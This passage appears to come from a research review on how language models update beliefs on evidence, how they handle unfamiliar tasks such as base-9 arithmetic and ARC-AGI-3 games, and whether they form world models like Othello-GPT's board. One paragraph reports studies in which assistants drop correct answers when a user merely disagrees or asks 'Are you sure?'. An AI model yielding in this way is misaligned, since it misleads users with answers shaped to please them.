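4. Work out how strongly the final answer depends on the old evidence and how strongly on the new. If a is the first slope and S the second, the old belief is worth 16 · a/S flips.

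For an ideal observer, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the belief carries as much weight as 64 flips. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | List, next 100 flips | Summary, next 100 flips | List, next flip | Summary, next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

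Suppose, for example, that half of the 64 old flips were heads and 12 of the 16 new ones are. The right prediction is then 55%. Before the new flips, a model that treats the old ones as worth 9 flips and a model that treats them as worth 151 would both predict 50%. Afterwards, the first would predict 65% and the second only 52%. Predictions that started out alike also moved by different amounts within single models. Li, Wu and colleagues chose cases where a list and a summary had produced almost the same prediction, then added the same new flips to both. In five of the six models tested this way, one prediction moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other.

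Their explanation is that the models keep no running count of the evidence. Each time a model answers, it makes a new estimate from the text in the prompt, so the layout of the text affects the result. Consistent with this, when three of the models reasoned in writing first, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 flips then had the weight of 58 to 67 flips, whether they were listed or summarized. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the miscount. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the list and the summary a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. This matters for chatbots that replace old conversations with summaries, because a summary can preserve the model's current answer and still change how it responds to the next piece of evidence.

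How much a model appears to update also depends on how the tester reads out its belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing a list of coin flips that was 25% heads with one that was 75% heads raised the probability of the model writing "heads" as the next outcome by about 37 percentage points. The model's stated estimate for the same coin rose by about one point. A tester who used only the stated estimate would conclude that the model had ignored the evidence.

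### Longer calculations with reasoning and code

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested harder problems. They first checked whether models' probabilities were consistent with one another. Someone who gives probabilities of 60% and 50% to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, should be willing to pay 60 cents and 50 cents for bets that each return one dollar if their outcome happens. Only one bet can win, so that person is sure to lose ten cents. They then had models play Twenty Questions and classify proteins in ProteinWorld, a simulation that generates new protein classes, experiments and probabilities for every game so that a model can't recall the answer from training.

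Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models matched the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could run simulations in code, they also came close to the correct probabilities on problems that have no exact formula. Updating failures in older or non-reasoning models are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do when the probabilities are well defined.

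Models that don't write out their calculations may still update poorly in long interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tracked the beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, through repeated games. The model's updates were about the right size in early rounds but too small in later ones.

### Forecasts before and after the news

A news report has no known Bayes factor, so *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) used human forecasters as the reference. Its test, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs, each made up of a yes-or-no question from the forecasting site Metaculus and a related news item. The model first rates the event's probability on a scale from 1 to 10, as of the day the question appeared. The prompt then gives a later date and the news, and the model rates the probability again. Yuan and colleagues compared the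 change in the model's rating with the change in the human forecast between the same two dates.

They conclude that models often move in the right direction but much too little. That overstates how often the models move in the right direction. The six models, all small, matched the humans on whether the forecast should go up, go down or stay the same in only 21% to 35% of cases, and random guessing would get 33%. When the prompt asked directly for the direction, the best model reached 49%. The coarse scale explains some of this, since a model that stays at 6 while the human forecast rises from 60% to 62% counts as wrong. But the models were also further from the human forecasts, on average, after reading the news than before. The two larger models agreed with the humans less often when given all the news since the question appeared than when given only the latest item.

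The ideal shift may also have been smaller than the human one. The forecasters' change reflects everything they learned between the two dates, whereas the model saw one headline and a short extract. Some models may also have learned the news in training, in which case reading it again should change their forecasts little. Yuan and colleagues used questions posted after October 2023, but the models came out in 2024 and 2025. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's training data may include information from after its announced cutoff, and that only the release date sets a strict limit.

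### Scientific results one at a time

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, scored models against experimental outcomes instead of human opinion. Each hypothesis in their benchmark predicts the result of a real experiment, for example that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and after each one it estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. About half of the hypotheses are true.

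The models differed about threefold in how far 16 results had moved them towards the truth. Qwen3, an open model answering without reasoning, had moved 4.37 decibans on average, and Claude Opus 5 had moved 1.39. Starting from even odds, these shifts give probabilities of 73% and 58%, as worked out above.

But the models didn't all start from even odds, and the same evidence changes a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. Evidence of 4.37 decibans raises a probability of 90% to 96%, and 1.39 decibans raise it to 93%. That gap is less than four points, compared with 15 when the starting probability is 50%. On genetics questions, one model that Igoe and colleagues trained gave the truth a probability of 73% before any evidence, and the evidence raised that by only five points. On questions about which genes cancer cells need, it started near 50% and gained 18 points.

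The comparison uses decibans because they remove this arithmetic effect, but they can't correct for prior exposure to the evidence. The results come from published data, and if a model learned them in training, its starting belief may already reflect them. It should then shift less than a model that sees them for the first time. A small shift can therefore mean either that a model underuses the evidence or that it had already learned it in training.

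A larger shift is not necessarily better either. Qwen3 moved furthest and had the worst Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Igoe and colleagues also compared the size of each update with the associated change in the odds that the hypothesis turned out to be true. Qwen3's updates were about eight times too large. Every model they tested, including Claude Opus 5, overreacted to some extent, although random variation in the models' answers exaggerates the effect. A model can overreact at each step and still move little overall, because updates in opposite directions cancel.

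Every model's average update was in the right direction, up for supporting results and down for contrary ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75. But the probabilities they gave were badly off. Their Brier scores were 0.288 and 0.277, worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give.

Language models have no general tendency to update too little. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested for this tendency in models that were planning chemistry and biology experiments, and found that they did not stubbornly keep their initial beliefs. The first batch of data seemed to replace most of those beliefs.

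### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

A prompt can also contradict the training data, either because the facts have changed or because the prompt is wrong. Suppose a model is 95% sure from its training data that Smith is a country's finance minister, but the prompt includes a government web page, dated this week, that names Jones. If the page is 99 times as likely to name Jones when he is the minister as when he isn't, the probability of Jones should rise from 5% to 84%. If the claim instead comes from an anonymous commenter, who is only 1.5 times as likely to make it when it is true as when it is false, the probability should rise to about 7%.

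A model that stays at 5% after reading the government page updates too little, and one that jumps to 84% because of the commenter's claim accepts claims too readily. The same model can have both faults. If a test measures only how often a model follows the prompt, a model that believes everything it reads can score well, and if it measures only resistance to false claims, so can a model that ignores all new evidence.

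In one part of the coin-flip study, the prompt reported a source's estimate of the coin's bias and said that the source had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. An ideal observer would give the less reliable source less weight and drop its estimate once the flips contradicted it. Li, Wu and colleagues found that only one of the six models they ran locally, Qwen3-32B, did both. Whether Llama-3.1-8B revised the reported figure depended partly on the wording of the question. After 16 new flips, it still repeated the figure when asked about the next 100 flips, but revised it when asked about the next flip.

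In conversation, models sometimes show the opposite fault and change their answers on too little evidence. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, cites experiments by Sharma and colleagues in which assistants sometimes gave up correct answers when a user disagreed, and by Laban and colleagues in which accuracy dropped after a challenge as slight as a request for reassurance. If users are about as likely to ask "Are you sure?" after a right answer as after a wrong one, the question provides almost no evidence and the answer should stay the same. But changing an answer after an objection can be rational, because people object more often to mistakes.

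### Dates and events after the cutoff

A model needs an estimate of its knowledge cutoff to treat reports of recent events correctly. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the cutoff dates that developers gave with the dates that their models gave when asked. The models' dates were often too early. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, but its developer gave August 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, but its developer gave January 2025.

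Models' answers to factual questions don't imply one consistent date either. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested versions of the open model OLMo 2, whose training data run to about 2023, on questions about recurring events, such as who holds a title. The chat-trained versions declined to answer 54% of the time and gave an up-to-date answer 25% of the time. A model that assumes too early a date might dismiss an accurate report from a later year as an error or fiction.

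Researchers can also create the conflict in the other direction, by telling a model to answer as if it knew nothing after a certain date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) does this with three models, including GPT-4o. Two of its question sets contain only questions that every model answers correctly without the instruction, so a failure can't be due to missing knowledge. For questions about how events would have turned out, a lenient score counts any answer that differs from the model's usual one, while a strict score requires the answer that was right at the earlier date. Only the strict score tests tracking, since a changed answer can still be wrong.

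A model that believed everything in its prompt would do well on tests that use only real news from after the training cutoff, such as EvolveCast, because that news is nearly always true. To detect this fault, a test would have to mix true reports with invented ones and vary how reliable the source is.

### Attempts to improve updating

The least invasive remedy is to have the model write down its belief, without changing its weights. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built a forecasting program that searches the web and, at each step, records a probability, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. He scored forecasts with the Brier Index, which is 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always answering 50%. Keeping this record raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's index from 70.2 to 73.2 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 2.0 points, but made no clear difference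 to GPT-5.4's.

Murphy also tried a stricter version, in which the model estimated how probable each piece of evidence would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and the program then applied Bayes' rule. This was less accurate than letting the model revise its probability informally. Exact arithmetic doesn't help much when the inputs are poor guesses, which may be why models do much better in ProteinWorld than on real questions.

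Training can improve the guesses. Igoe and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3 with a reward based on the Brier score, which is highest on average when the stated probability matches the model's true confidence. The best copy made updates close to the right size and had a Brier score of 0.193, compared with 0.334 for the original model (lower is better). Another version, trained to output a single number instead of text, scored 0.177, but its updates were still considerably too large, so good final forecasts don't guarantee updates of the right size.

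To see whether the improvement transferred, they trained that second version on two of the three fields of biology and tested it on the third. It kept 58% to 86% of the gain in calibration but essentially none of the gain in telling true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration gain may have transferred partly because about half of the hypotheses were true in every field. A model that had only learned to keep its probabilities centred on 50% would therefore have looked better calibrated in a new field too.

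### Bayesian fine-tuning

Another approach trains a model to copy an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model picks one of three flights for a user and is then told which one the user preferred. The model has to infer the user's preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price from the user's choices.

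One copy of Gemma-2 9B, a small open model, learned to give the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. Another copy learned to give the user's true choice. The true choice is always right, but early in a conversation there is too little evidence to infer it. The program's recommendations, including its mistakes, show what to conclude from the evidence so far. On new conversations, the first copy agreed with the program 84% of the time and the second 69%. Guessing would agree 33% of the time.

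Tsvilodub and colleagues then tested whether the copies used beliefs about the user to make their recommendations. They could read estimates of the user's preferences from the activations of both copies. When they inserted activations representing a different preference, the Bayes-trained copy's recommendation changed when the new belief required it to, and otherwise stayed the same, in 77% of cases. The other copy's recommendation did so in 52% of cases, close to chance. Random changes of the same size to the activations had almost no effect, so disturbing the network doesn't by itself explain the result.

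They also used the exact formula to compute the best recommendation from the beliefs they had read out. This raised agreement with the Bayesian program by 9 points for the copy trained on true choices, which had information about the user that it wasn't using. Agreement rose by only 2 points for the Bayes-trained copy, which already used nearly all its information. Most of that copy's remaining errors came from imperfect beliefs.

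The Bayes-trained copy kept its advantage when the researchers reordered the evidence or made some of the user's choices random, and the overall pattern was the same in two other small models. But all of these tests used flights with the same four features, so they don't show that the model would update better on a medical report. The biology results are a reason for caution, because the scale of the probabilities transferred there but the ability to judge evidence did not.

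### What matching Bayes' rule leaves unexplained

Wu argues that even if a model matched Bayes' rule on every test, this would not explain where its concepts come from. Bayes' rule redistributes probability among hypotheses that the learner can already represent. In an example Wu borrows from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and revises the probabilities that it is green, blue or violet. The revision may follow the rules perfectly, but it doesn't explain how the person came to understand "green".

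For causal claims, Wu draws on David Hume, who held that we get the idea of a necessary connection from a feeling. After seeing one kind of event follow another many times, we feel our mind pass from the earlier event to the later one. A program could reproduce the changes in expectation without anything that plays the role of this feeling. Wu leaves open whether language models have such feelings, and doesn't claim that learning from text rules out causal knowledge.

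The strongest counterexample Wu considers is a program by Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum. It starts with a symbol that has no meaning and learns laws that give the symbol the role of an intervention, so a learner can acquire at least part of a causal concept. Wu accepts this but replies that the program relied on more than updating, including built-in detectors for cues such as one object setting another in motion. Someone who thinks a concept's meaning consists in its role could also reject Hume's demand for a feeling. Tests of prediction are unlikely to settle that dispute, because both sides can expect the same predictions.

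A more modest part of Wu's argument doesn't depend on Hume. Wu describes two systems that store the same probability, update it by the same rule and report it correctly when asked. One uses the probability to classify the next input, while the other ignores it and follows a fixed rule. Comparing their reported probabilities couldn't tell them apart. The flight experiments test whether a model uses its stored belief by changing that belief and observing the recommendation. They don't answer the question of origin, because the researchers chose the four features and supplied them in every prompt.

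## Tests on unfamiliar tasks and environments

The flight experiments all used one kind of task, with the same four features in every prompt. Other experiments test systems on new tasks. Researchers either alter a familiar task so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, or build a task that no training text describes.

### Altered versions of familiar tasks

In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten, the same sum is 100. The procedure is otherwise the same, so a model that has learned how to add should do about equally well in both, while one that mostly recalls sums will do much worse in base 9. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered 11 tasks in this way. For example, models had to run programs in a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, or check chess openings with the knights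 and bishops swapped.

GPT-4 was more than 95% accurate at addition in base 10 and less than 20% accurate in base 9, according to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*. Wu and colleagues also asked much easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that models understood the altered rules. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstood instructions probably explain little of the drop across the 11 tasks.

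All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. The need for an extra digit can't by itself explain the lower scores in base 11, because base 16 needs six extra digits and the models did better in it. Models that did well on the ordinary tasks also tended to do well on the altered ones, so at least part of the skill carried over.

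Accuracy can also depend on how likely the right answer is as a piece of text. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. Both tasks have a single right answer that doesn't depend on probability. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to training on next-word prediction, which biases the model towards common text even when the task requires something else.

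Training for reasoning reduced the effect without removing it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same researchers tested OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. On rare versions of common tasks, such as forming acronyms from second letters instead of first ones, o1 did about as well as on the common versions. But it wrote far more reasoning for the rare acronyms, and a performance gap reappeared when the researchers made a sorting task harder.

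In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a large set of arithmetic problems. The models solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but on average they left 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems unsolved. Multiplication is harder than addition in any base, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliarity. On three-digit addition in base 7, a model with only 1.5 billion weights solved 8% of the problems at the first attempt and 98% within 32, so it could carry out the procedure but not reliably. None of the eight was a frontier model, and the best systems of 2026 may have no difficulty with base 7, especially if they can run code.

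### Randomly generated languages

An altered task still resembles the original. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) avoids this by drawing tasks at random. Each task is defined by a machine with three states. Each letter the machine reads (a, b or c) moves it to one of these states, and it outputs 1 in some states and 0 in the others. There are 78,786 such machines.

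One of the machines in effect keeps a running total, with a, b and c worth 0, 1 and 2, and outputs 1 whenever the total is divisible by 3. The letters b, c, a, b give totals of 1, 3, 3 and 4, so the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. A model receives 30 letters with the outputs for the first 29 and has to supply the last one. It can't always do this from the last letter and the previous output, because an output of 0 means the total could leave a remainder of 1 or 2, and the model needs earlier letters to tell which. In another version, the model has to complete a string so that the machine's final output is 1.

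Gupta and colleagues compared the models with two simple programs. A lookup program finds earlier occurrences of the last three characters and copies what usually followed them. A brute-force program tries every three-state machine and keeps those that fit the examples.

| Method | Next output | Completing a string |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the last three characters | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Brute force | 96.4% | 100% |
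| GPT-5, examples only | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5, told the structure | 96.7% | 87.5% |

GPT-5 did worse than the lookup program on both versions when it had only the examples. It matched brute force at predicting the next output when the prompt explained that a three-state machine generated the examples, so it could find the particular rule once the prompt described the kind of rule to look for. For completing strings, one description of the machine helped and another made GPT-5 worse.

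Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models can't generalise to entirely new language problems. This seems too strong, because the lookup program's designers built in the assumption that the last few characters matter most, which suits these languages well, while GPT-5 had to consider many other kinds of pattern. Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on only 30 languages, and it was the newest model in the comparison, so the results don't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

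### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games, made by the foundation's own studio, in which the kind of rule is also unknown and the system has to act to find it. Each game has a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between moves. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

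To set a standard, the foundation had 486 members of the public try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people completed each game on their first encounter with it, though a typical person would not complete them all.

The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI system's score for a completed level is

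(baseline actions / AI's actions)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions. A system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The foundation stops the run at that point, five times the baseline. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels the weights are 1 to 5, so a system that matches the baseline on two levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so the score measures how much experience of the game a system needs, regardless of how much it computes between moves.

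### Failures in early 2026

In March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize examined 160 replays from two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how that helped it win. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined these into a plan to reproduce the target picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout and wasted its moves on rules that didn't apply. This resembles GPT-4's trouble with base 9, where the familiar procedure also interfered.

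In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions by acting on a mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The theory was good enough for that level, but the second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered. Completing a level is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned the rules.

### GPT-6 Astra's results

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard set-up, which passes on only the notes that the model saves. Its best score was 99.9% when ARC Prize tested it with a set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table gives the figures from ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, all for non-public games.

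| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When it kept its reasoning and ran at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. A system that played like a typical successful person would beat the baseline on only about half the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. People are still much cheaper, since ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt, while the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game.

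### Building rules from observation

Astra's notes help explain how it did this. In a game with extendable coloured bars, it invented a shorthand that recorded the length of each bar, the coordinates of the control that changed it, and an ordered plan such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another game it recorded the turn number and the player's position, direction and whether it was carrying anything. These notes separate the game's current state from the rules for changing it, which a player needs to do to plan several moves ahead. Opus 4.7 identified the effects of single keys but did not turn them into rules it could plan with.

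Written reasoning is often poor evidence of how a model reached its answer, because the model might have given the same answer without it. Astra's notes are better evidence than most because, in the standard set-up, they are the only thing it carries from one move to the next. If Astra uses a rule it discovered earlier that isn't visible on the screen, the rule must have come from the notes.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. Another of its programs compared its predictions with what happened in the game, so a failed prediction could reveal a wrong rule before it spoiled a plan. These runs measure the model together with its tools, which the human testers did not have.

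### Why keeping the reasoning mattered

The screen doesn't show what earlier moves revealed, so the agent has to remember it, as the theorem on memory implies. With notes alone, Astra had to choose what to record before it was clear which details would matter, then reconstruct its understanding of the game at every move. When its reasoning was kept, Astra avoided much of this work and used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved both ways.

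More reasoning effort did not make up for losing the saved state. Astra scored 96.7% with its state kept and reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% with only notes and maximum effort. At the "none" setting there should be little reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may come from access to the earlier conversation. The comparison can't separate the effect of keeping the conversation from that of keeping the reasoning, because the set-up that keeps state preserves both.

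### Adaptation, practice or memory

The scores have three plausible explanations: Astra may be good at adapting to new situations in general, it may have trained on similar games, or its results may depend mainly on how much it can remember.

Memory explains the difference between the two columns, since the model is the same in both. The earlier models took the test in March with the standard set-up, so the like-for-like rise is from 0.5% to 62.7%, which is still large. Some of their failures may also have come from the set-up. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University let Opus 4.6 run code to search the record of its past moves. Its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. However, memory can't fully explain Astra's success, because a system can only remember rules it has already worked out.

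Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle collections used in the experiments on test-time training. Those puzzles represent colours as numbers, and Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt did not name the benchmark or explain which number stood for which colour.

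ARC Prize does not report whether OpenAI trained Astra on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Even if OpenAI did, recalling solutions would not have been enough, because the private games have largely different mechanics from the public ones and Astra had to discover each game's rules within a limited number of moves. Its results are good evidence that it can adapt within a game, but much weaker evidence of how far that ability extends. Practice could have taught Astra how to explore small grid games without making it equally good at exploring an unfamiliar accounting system. Testing it in an environment without a grid or the same few controls would help show whether the ability extends beyond such games.

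ARC Prize regards the result as a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The environments are deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals, unlike much of the real world. In a deterministic game, pressing a key once shows what it does in that situation. If a key worked only 70% of the time, the player would need many more trials to learn the rule. A fixed goal also means that the player never has to detect a change in what counts as success.

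### Checking that a task is new

Outside test designers can't search secret training data for a task, so they have to rely on how they made the task to keep it unfamiliar. One safeguard is to select tasks at random. A few of the 78,786 three-state machines, such as the running total, are well known, but a random draw will rarely pick one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their altered tasks probably appear online, in which case performance on truly new variants could be worse than they measured.

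The ARC Prize Foundation tried to make games that didn't resemble existing video games or one another. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, if the separate solutions took 200 lines each, a joint program of 200 lines or fewer would suggest that the games were too similar. The foundation also keeps 110 of the 135 games private. It uses half of these to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the developers' systems. It reserves the other half for its competition.

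These precautions make it unlikely that a model was trained on the particular games, but they can't show that it was never trained on the same kind of game. Clues such as Gemini's colour code can reveal such training, but developers would have to disclose their training data to rule it out.

### Evidence beyond the score

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argue that a high score, a convincing record of reasoning and a low number of actions don't show that a system adapts to evidence. A system that takes few actions does less trial and error in the game, but it may still search through a huge number of possibilities between moves. They want testers to change the evidence deliberately and compare what the system does next.

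Their example is an ARC-AGI-3 game in which the player moves an object by its two ends, one white and one dark grey. Suppose an agent has concluded that the white end can move and the grey end is fixed. The tester saves the game at this point and continues it in four ways, with the same computing budget each time.

| New evidence | Appropriate response |
|---|---|
| Clicking the grey end makes the two ends swap roles | Give up the claim that the grey end is fixed |
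| Clicking an empty cell moves the white end there | Keep the claim that the white end can move |
| Clicking an obstacle does nothing | Keep both claims |
| None | Continue as before |

An agent that revises its theory only in the first case is responding to the evidence. If it revises its theory in all four cases, it is unstable, and if it keeps clicking until something works, it is searching without learning the rule. Starting every branch from the same history keeps earlier differences between runs from affecting the comparison. Repeating each branch several times helps separate the effect of the evidence from random variation in the agent's output.

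Kim and Kim propose a similar comparison between tasks. The tester makes one version of a puzzle that changes only its appearance and another that changes only its rule. In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, coloured cells drop to the bottom of their columns. Adding a grey background changes the appearance, while making connected cells fall as a single object changes the rule. A system that has learned the rule should still solve the puzzle with the grey background and should also adjust to the falling objects. Most of the altered tasks from 2023 changed only the rule. Adding versions with only a superficial change would show how much of the lost accuracy came from the new rule and how much from any departure from the usual format.

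This is the test for tracking applied to a system that learns as it goes. Kim and Kim give worked examples but did not run the comparisons on any model. They also point out that different internal mechanisms could produce the same pattern of revisions.

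## Tests of whether predictions rest on a model of the world

An agent that revises its theory of a game at the right moments might have a model of the game, or it might have many habits that lead to the same revisions. A model of how a domain works lets a system find answers in situations that no example covered and no habit fits. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart by looking inside networks and by inferring from their behaviour what they represent. Most of this work uses small networks trained on one game or one city, because there the researchers know what the right model is.

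### The argument over form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, because the text supplies only form. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between the form and what the speaker wants to convey, which concerns something outside language.

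They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk easily. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can reuse a reply that B gave to similarly worded messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

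The opposing view is that training a network to predict text well rewards it for representing what the text is about. People write about a world in which objects persist and obey rules, so tracking those objects often predicts the next sentence better than recalling similar wordings. The philosopher Ben Levinstein holds a moderate version of this view. In *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, published in Communications of the ACM, he describes the models' knowledge as hypotheses about some components of the world, used alongside shallower rules of thumb.

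These views predict different results on inputs outside the training data. If Bender and Koller are right, a text-only system should do well where similar wording calls for a similar reply, and fail where the answer depends on how things are in the world. A system with a world model should handle new wordings and combinations as long as the same rules apply. Levinstein's view predicts that performance on such inputs will be uneven.

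The bear question is no longer a good test. A current chatbot would surely give better advice than GPT-2 did, but people have written so much about bears that good advice wouldn't show that the chatbot has a model of the world. Many current models also learn from images or from running code, so an argument about systems trained on form alone doesn't fully apply to them.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as meaning. Bender and Koller point out that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of physical objects. A network might represent exactly how coconuts, ropes and catapults relate to one another and still fail at this. Experiments on games and maps can show whether training on prediction alone leads a network to represent the things behind the sequences, but they can't settle whether a network that does so grasps meaning.

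### Reading the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games. The network received each game only as a list of squares in the order of play, without the rules or a picture of the board. Its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy.

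Memorised games can't explain this. The researchers trained another copy on data that left out one of the four possible first moves, and with it about a quarter of the games. That copy chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

The researchers tested whether the network represents the board with a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the world from a network's activations.

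1. Run the network on many games and record its activations after each move.
2. Train the probe to predict from these activations whether each square is black, white or empty.
3. Test the probe on activations that it did not train on.
4. Repeat all this with an untrained network, to see how much a probe can extract from activations that reflect no learning.

The best probe, a small neural network, misclassified 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% when applied to the untrained network. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, misclassified more than 20%.

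*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains this by showing that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the current player rather than whether it is black. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a weighted sum for "black" would have to reverse after every move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of the squares correctly.

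The researchers then edited the board inside the network to see whether the predicted moves would change. Suppose four squares in a row hold mine, yours, yours and nothing. The current player can take the empty square, because that traps the two discs in between. If the disc at the far end becomes "yours", nothing is trapped along that row and the move is no longer legal. Nanda and colleagues made such changes by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations x:

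x′ = x + α · (direction for "yours").

The list of moves that the network received stayed the same. Over 1,000 tests, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. An average of 2.7 predictions were wrong by this standard without the edit, and only 0.10 with it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had got similar results with a more complicated edit, even for boards that no legal game can produce. The results on those boards are the best evidence that the network uses its internal board, since no game in the training data could have supplied the answers.

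The network's internal board doesn't fully explain its predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this became more common towards the end. Simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts, much as Levinstein suggests.

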